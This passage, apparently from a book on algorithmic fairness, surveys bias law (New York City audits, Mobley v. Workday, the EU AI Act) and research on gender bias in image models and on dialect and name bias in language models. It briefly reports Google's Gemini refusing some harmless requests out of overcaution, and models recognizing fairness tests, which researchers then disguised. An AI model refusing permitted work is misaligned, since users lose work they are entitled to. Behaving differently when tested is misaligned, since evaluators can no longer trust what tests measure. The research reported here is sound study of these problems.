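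Other states have focused on automated decisions. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. California regulations in force since October 2025 allow an employer's bias testing, or its failure to test, to count as evidence in a discrimination case. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed its effective date in 2025.

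### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a narrower rule since July 2023. An employer that relies substantially on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. In an invented example, a tool screens 280 people:

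| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 60 | 27 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White women | 80 | 32 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Black women | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.60 |

Comparing all Black applicants with all white applicants gives a ratio of 0.86, which hides how badly Black women do. The city therefore also requires ratios for combinations of race and sex.

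The rule sets no minimum ratio. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer in New York can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, subject to other discrimination laws. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects good workers, so Narayanan's random scorer would do well on it. It doesn't show what caused a gap, either. The lender's ratio would be 0.25 with the uncorrected records and 0.50 with the corrected ones, but an auditor couldn't tell from either figure alone how much of the gap was error.

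The rule encourages measurement and publicity but lets employers choose the remedy. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool matters enough to fall under the rule, so outsiders cannot tell who is breaking it.

### The Workday case

New York's duty falls on the employer, although a software company usually builds the tool. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether the software company can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

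In July 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate-impact claims proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

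The agency theory is one answer to the problem of many hands, because a company that takes over part of a decision also takes on some of the liability for it. It also suits a market in which many employers use the same product, because only the vendor can correct a fault for all of them.

The case also shows the limits of the federal retreat, because Mobley does not need the EEOC to sue on his behalf. Claims like his would still be harder to win if judges adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, though his age claim rests on a separate statute.

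### Data duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires more of the work to be done before a system reaches the market. It classes systems for credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and some police work as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and watch for feedback loops like those in predictive policing.

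This mostly writes the statistical account into law. A provider would have to look for repayments missing from B's records, but accurate records of B's lower savings could meet the standard. The reference to unlawful discrimination goes somewhat further, because EU law also forbids indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact and which a business can likewise justify.

Article 10 also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, which many companies avoid using. Providers may do this only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data will do, and they must protect the data and delete them afterwards. Using sensitive data makes it easier to find out whether the missing repayments belong mainly to one group, but Article 10 does not by itself authorize a lower threshold for that group.

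The Act gives less space to the institutional form of the systemic account, which it addresses in Article 27. Before a bank uses a high-risk credit score, it must assess how the score fits into its procedures, whom it could harm, how staff will supervise it and how people can complain. A bank could meet this duty without changing any decisions, but it would at least have to consider what happens after a person is scored.

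These duties were to apply to credit and hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards companies need were not ready. The later date applies only if the European Parliament and the member states have approved the change.

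## Bias in language and image models

The EU's AI Act requires training data to be as free of errors as possible. In a credit file, an error might be a good payer recorded as a defaulter. An error is harder to define in millions of captioned photographs from the web. An image model learns from such photographs to draw a picture that fits a written request, called a prompt. A language model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word. When somebody asks an image model for an engineer, no later event will show whether it should have drawn a man or a woman.

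"Accurate" output can mean output that matches the training data, matches present society, or meets a norm about what the pictures ought to show. Supporters of the statistical account have to choose one of these standards before they can measure an error, and their choice may determine whether they find one.

### Women among the engineers

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines Stable Diffusion, an image model whose training data are public. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of the images of engineers that the model generated, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its data.

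Captions often state a person's sex, especially when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts given to the image model never mentioned sex. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions also left it out, 10% showed women, the same share as in the model's own pictures of engineers.

For present society, Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use American labour statistics, in which 16% of engineers were women in 2023. A model that draws women 10% of the time therefore does well or badly depending on the standard:

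| Standard | Target share of women | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | 15 points |
| Training pictures whose captions don't mention sex | 10% | None |
| American engineers in 2023 | 16% | 6 points |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 50% | 40 points |

Choosing between the top two rows is a technical question about which captions most resemble the prompt. Across 62 occupations, using more similar captions cut the apparent exaggeration from 12.6 points to 4.4. The 16% target depends on the country, and an image model has users in many countries. The 50% target needs a moral argument. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that researchers rarely defend their targets, and it notes that matching labour statistics also presupposes a value. If barriers keep women out of engineering, a model that drew exactly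 16% women would have no statistical bias relative to the American workforce but would still have societal bias.

Whether an image model counts as biased can depend on the standard used. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) tested image models against Finnish employment statistics. Ideogram drew women in 98.3% of its pictures of jobs where over 90% of Finnish workers are women, and in 34.8% of its pictures of male-dominated jobs. It matched the workforce well but would fail a standard requiring equal numbers of women and men in each job. DALL·E 3 fails both standards, because it drew no women in the male-dominated jobs and drew them in fewer than half of its pictures of the female-dominated ones.

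Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not reliably done better. Gupta and Brown used four successive versions to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. From the oldest version to the newest, men made up 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% of the people pictured. In every version, 96–97% of the engineers were men. One version drew women in only 22% of its pictures of social workers, although 82% of American social workers are women. Exaggerated stereotypes cannot explain this, because the stereotypical social worker is a woman. The model seems to draw a man by default, which looks like an ordinary error that its developers could measure and reduce. Midjourney, a commercial product, may have a similar default. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), it drew a man for 73.9% of the prompts that did not specify a sex, which covered 67 occupations.

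### What is the harm?

Researchers who report that images show too few women still need to say whom this harms. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Language (Technology) is Power* that research on language systems often leaves this out. They read 146 papers on "bias" and sorted the papers' motives and methods by type of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes jobs, credit or other resources unfairly. A representational harm occurs when it stereotypes, demeans or ignores a group. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About a third of the papers had no apparent moral motive, and many of these were concerned with system performance.

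The papers also used "racial bias" for different things. Some meant that a program associated Black names with unpleasant words. Others meant that a filter rated tweets as more offensive if they contained features of African American English, a behaviour that directly affects the people who write them. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom, in what way and why.

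One objection to showing only male engineers is that girls who see these pictures are less likely to consider the job, a causal claim that researchers could test. Another is that the pictures are disrespectful to women who are already engineers, whether or not they affect anyone's career. Someone who objects only to the disrespect might be content if 16% of the engineers pictured were women, while someone who wants to change girls' expectations might want 50%.

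Kinjal Dave of the research institute Data & Society would use the word "bias" less. Dave argues that because the word comes from the psychology of individual perception, it leads people to think of an algorithm as a flawed person and draws attention away from the institutions behind it. This is a fair warning, but a new word would not be enough, because a paper on "algorithmic racism" could be just as vague about the harm.

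### Prejudice about dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested language models for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a version of each in standard American English. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model assigned to continuations like "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompts never mentioned race. Because people who use different dialects may also write about different things, they repeated the test with unpaired tweets.

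The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the most advanced of which was GPT-4. When they asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Across the models, the adjectives linked to the dialect agreed most closely with the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 study, and hardly at all with those from 2012.

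The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English.

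The evidence of prejudice comes from comparing the models' answers to paired tweets that differ only in dialect. No court decides cases like this, so there is no correct verdict to check the answers against. The diagnosis still depends on which of the three standards is used. The web contains a good deal of text that mocks the dialect, so the models may have accurately reflected their training data. Compared with present society, they were decades out of date, if people answered the 2012 survey honestly.

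The result about jobs is less clear. Hofmann and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of African American English earn less than comparable speakers of standard English. A model that predicts less prestigious jobs for them may be partly right about an unequal society. An employer that used this prediction to choose whom to interview would help keep them in those jobs.

Two common remedies, larger models and preference training, did not reduce prejudice against speakers of the dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice. In preference training, people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers those people prefer. GPT-3.5 had this training, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, the average favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For speakers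 of the dialect, it did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03).

### The dialect gap in newer models

The gap has persisted across several generations of models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026. He gave them short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about the writers. All 19 were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 percentage points.

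The hireability result is based on only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg built from a list of the dialect's grammatical features. Real applicants may use fewer of these features in a cover letter, and Hofmann and colleagues found that prejudice increased with the density of the features. The true gap in hiring could therefore be much smaller. But 19 models from nine organizations showed the same effect, so one company's mistake is unlikely to explain it.

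The models were also 77 points less likely to call the texts in African American English professional. This answer could be accurate about employers if "professional" means what a typical employer would call professional, but dialect is poor evidence if the word means fit for doing a job well. Either meaning fits the question, so even a well-designed test of a language model can leave it unclear what counts as a correct answer.

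*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate paired tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately. Employers compare applicants with each other, so separate ratings may understate the bias in hiring. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found dialect bias in judgements about housing as well, for both African American English and Nigerian varieties of English.

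### Names on job applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested language models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced applications with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or sex.

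Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any measured effect of race. The models often recognized an obvious fairness test, so the researchers disguised the contrast by mixing candidates of different quality. The rankings of loan applicants and patients were too imprecise to rule out small gaps. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, likewise found little or no bias by name in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

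Bias against minority names in résumé screening seems to have largely disappeared from current models, but the dialect gap remains. The 19 models that Törnberg tested rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points. He suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores, but few people think to rewrite an application in another dialect. This explanation fits the pattern, though he did not examine how the companies trained their models.

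A name test also measures only what Bohren and colleagues call direct discrimination, because both applicants in a pair have the same schooling and past jobs. It misses how earlier discrimination affected the schooling and jobs listed on real CVs. This omission matters more when many employers use the same model, and it limits what name tests could prove in a case like the one against Workday.

### When groups should be treated differently

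In February 2024 people asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era, and some of the soldiers it drew were Black or Asian. Google soon stopped it from drawing people. The company explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The program had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

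Google had presumably been trying to avoid results like the 10% of engineers. A norm of variety is defensible for "an engineer", where the user has left the person's sex and race open. Google mistakenly applied the same norm to requests for historical soldiers, which do not leave them open in the same way.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, trace such failures to the idea that fairness always means treating groups alike. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 were built on that idea. But a model that ignores differences between groups gives wrong answers when those differences matter. For example, a synagogue may prefer a Jewish candidate for its executive director, and the American military draft has applied only to men.

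They wrote eight tests with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let A be the number of questions in the first half where the model correctly picks out a group, and W the number in the other half where it wrongly does so. Then

difference awareness = A / 1,000, and contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

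Suppose half of a test's 2,000 questions call for distinguishing between groups and the other half call for treating them alike. A model that answers 600 of the first half correctly and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the others scores 60% for difference awareness (600 of 1,000) and 75% on the second measure (600 of 800). A model that always treats everyone alike scores zero for difference awareness. A tester needs both figures because a model that always picks out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 100% on the first measure but only 50% on the second.

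Of the ten models tested, GPT-4o was among the fairest by older measures, scoring at least 97%, but it seldom reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made it worse. In some cases, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then denied any difference.

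Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. In one of their normative tests, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black management analysts, and the expected answer is yes. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject this answer even if they accepted every figure about the occupation. The researchers recognize this and advise people to choose the tests whose values they share.

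Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tried to improve newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by having them first decide whether a situation calls for treating groups differently and only then answer. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, but that score doesn't account for cases where a model wrongly distinguishes between groups. The models can recognize differences but are still poor at judging when a difference should matter. GPT-5.6 Luna decided in favour of different treatment on 96.7% of the questions about representation at work, when the right figure was 50%, but on only 10.6% of the questions about cultural appropriation.

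### What the federal order asks for

The Gemini episode also affected policy. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which criticises a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires truthful answers to factual questions, respect for historical accuracy, and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

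The order covers government purchases, so companies may still sell other models to everyone else. It is easy to follow for pictures of Nazi-era soldiers, because there is a historical record. It is less clear how to follow it for pictures of "an engineer". An unadjusted model may produce 3% or 4% women, which is too low for American engineers. Raising the share to 16% would bring the pictures closer to the facts, but it would take a deliberate adjustment for sex. Raising it to 50% looks more like the kind of judgement that the order calls on developers to avoid or disclose. Supporters of the systemic account would add that reproducing an unjust society is not neutral either.

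### Changing the model or limiting its use

*Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) compares AI to a mirror of society and divides the remedies for bias into choosing better data, adjusting the algorithm, and deciding when to use it. Most efforts to reduce bias in language models have focused on the data and the algorithm.

Filters meant to remove offensive text before training can also remove harmless text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters delete a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. A model may then learn about the dialect mostly from people who don't speak it. The same paper reports that reward models, which score answers during preference training, also tend to give the dialect lower scores. A simple improvement is to instruct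 the human raters better. Blodgett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less likely to label tweets in the dialect as offensive after researchers told them about dialect differences.

Telling a model to avoid bias is the easiest remedy to apply. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included realistic details. The models then favoured Black and female candidates.

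Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which it converts text. They found the directions in which these numbers vary with race and sex, and neutralized them as the model ran. This kept the gaps below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance. The method suits a screening tool, for which race should make no difference, much better than it would suit a history tutor. There is also no reason to expect an edit based on race and sex to remove a penalty for dialect.

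To reduce dialect bias, Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give a tweet in African American English the same score as its standard English version. This narrowed the gap between dialects for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared them side by side.

The systemic account adds the option of not using the model for some decisions. Xiang gives the example of American cities and states that suspended police use of face recognition. Hofmann and colleagues call the use of language models in hiring and criminal justice "inherently problematic". An employer could use a model to extract qualifications from a CV but not to score how the applicant writes. A court could reach verdicts without language models, which would prevent the models' dialect gap from affecting verdicts without anyone having to find its cause.

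The decision would then go back to people, who have prejudices about dialect too. In one experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he used African American English. An employer that drops a model for this reason should test its recruiters with the same pairs of texts.

Developers can let users make some of the choices instead of banning image models from drawing engineers, which would make little sense. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating a sentence about a doctor into English has to guess the doctor's sex. Wang and colleagues describe how Google Translate offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image program could similarly show several engineers, although a user in a hurry may just take the first.
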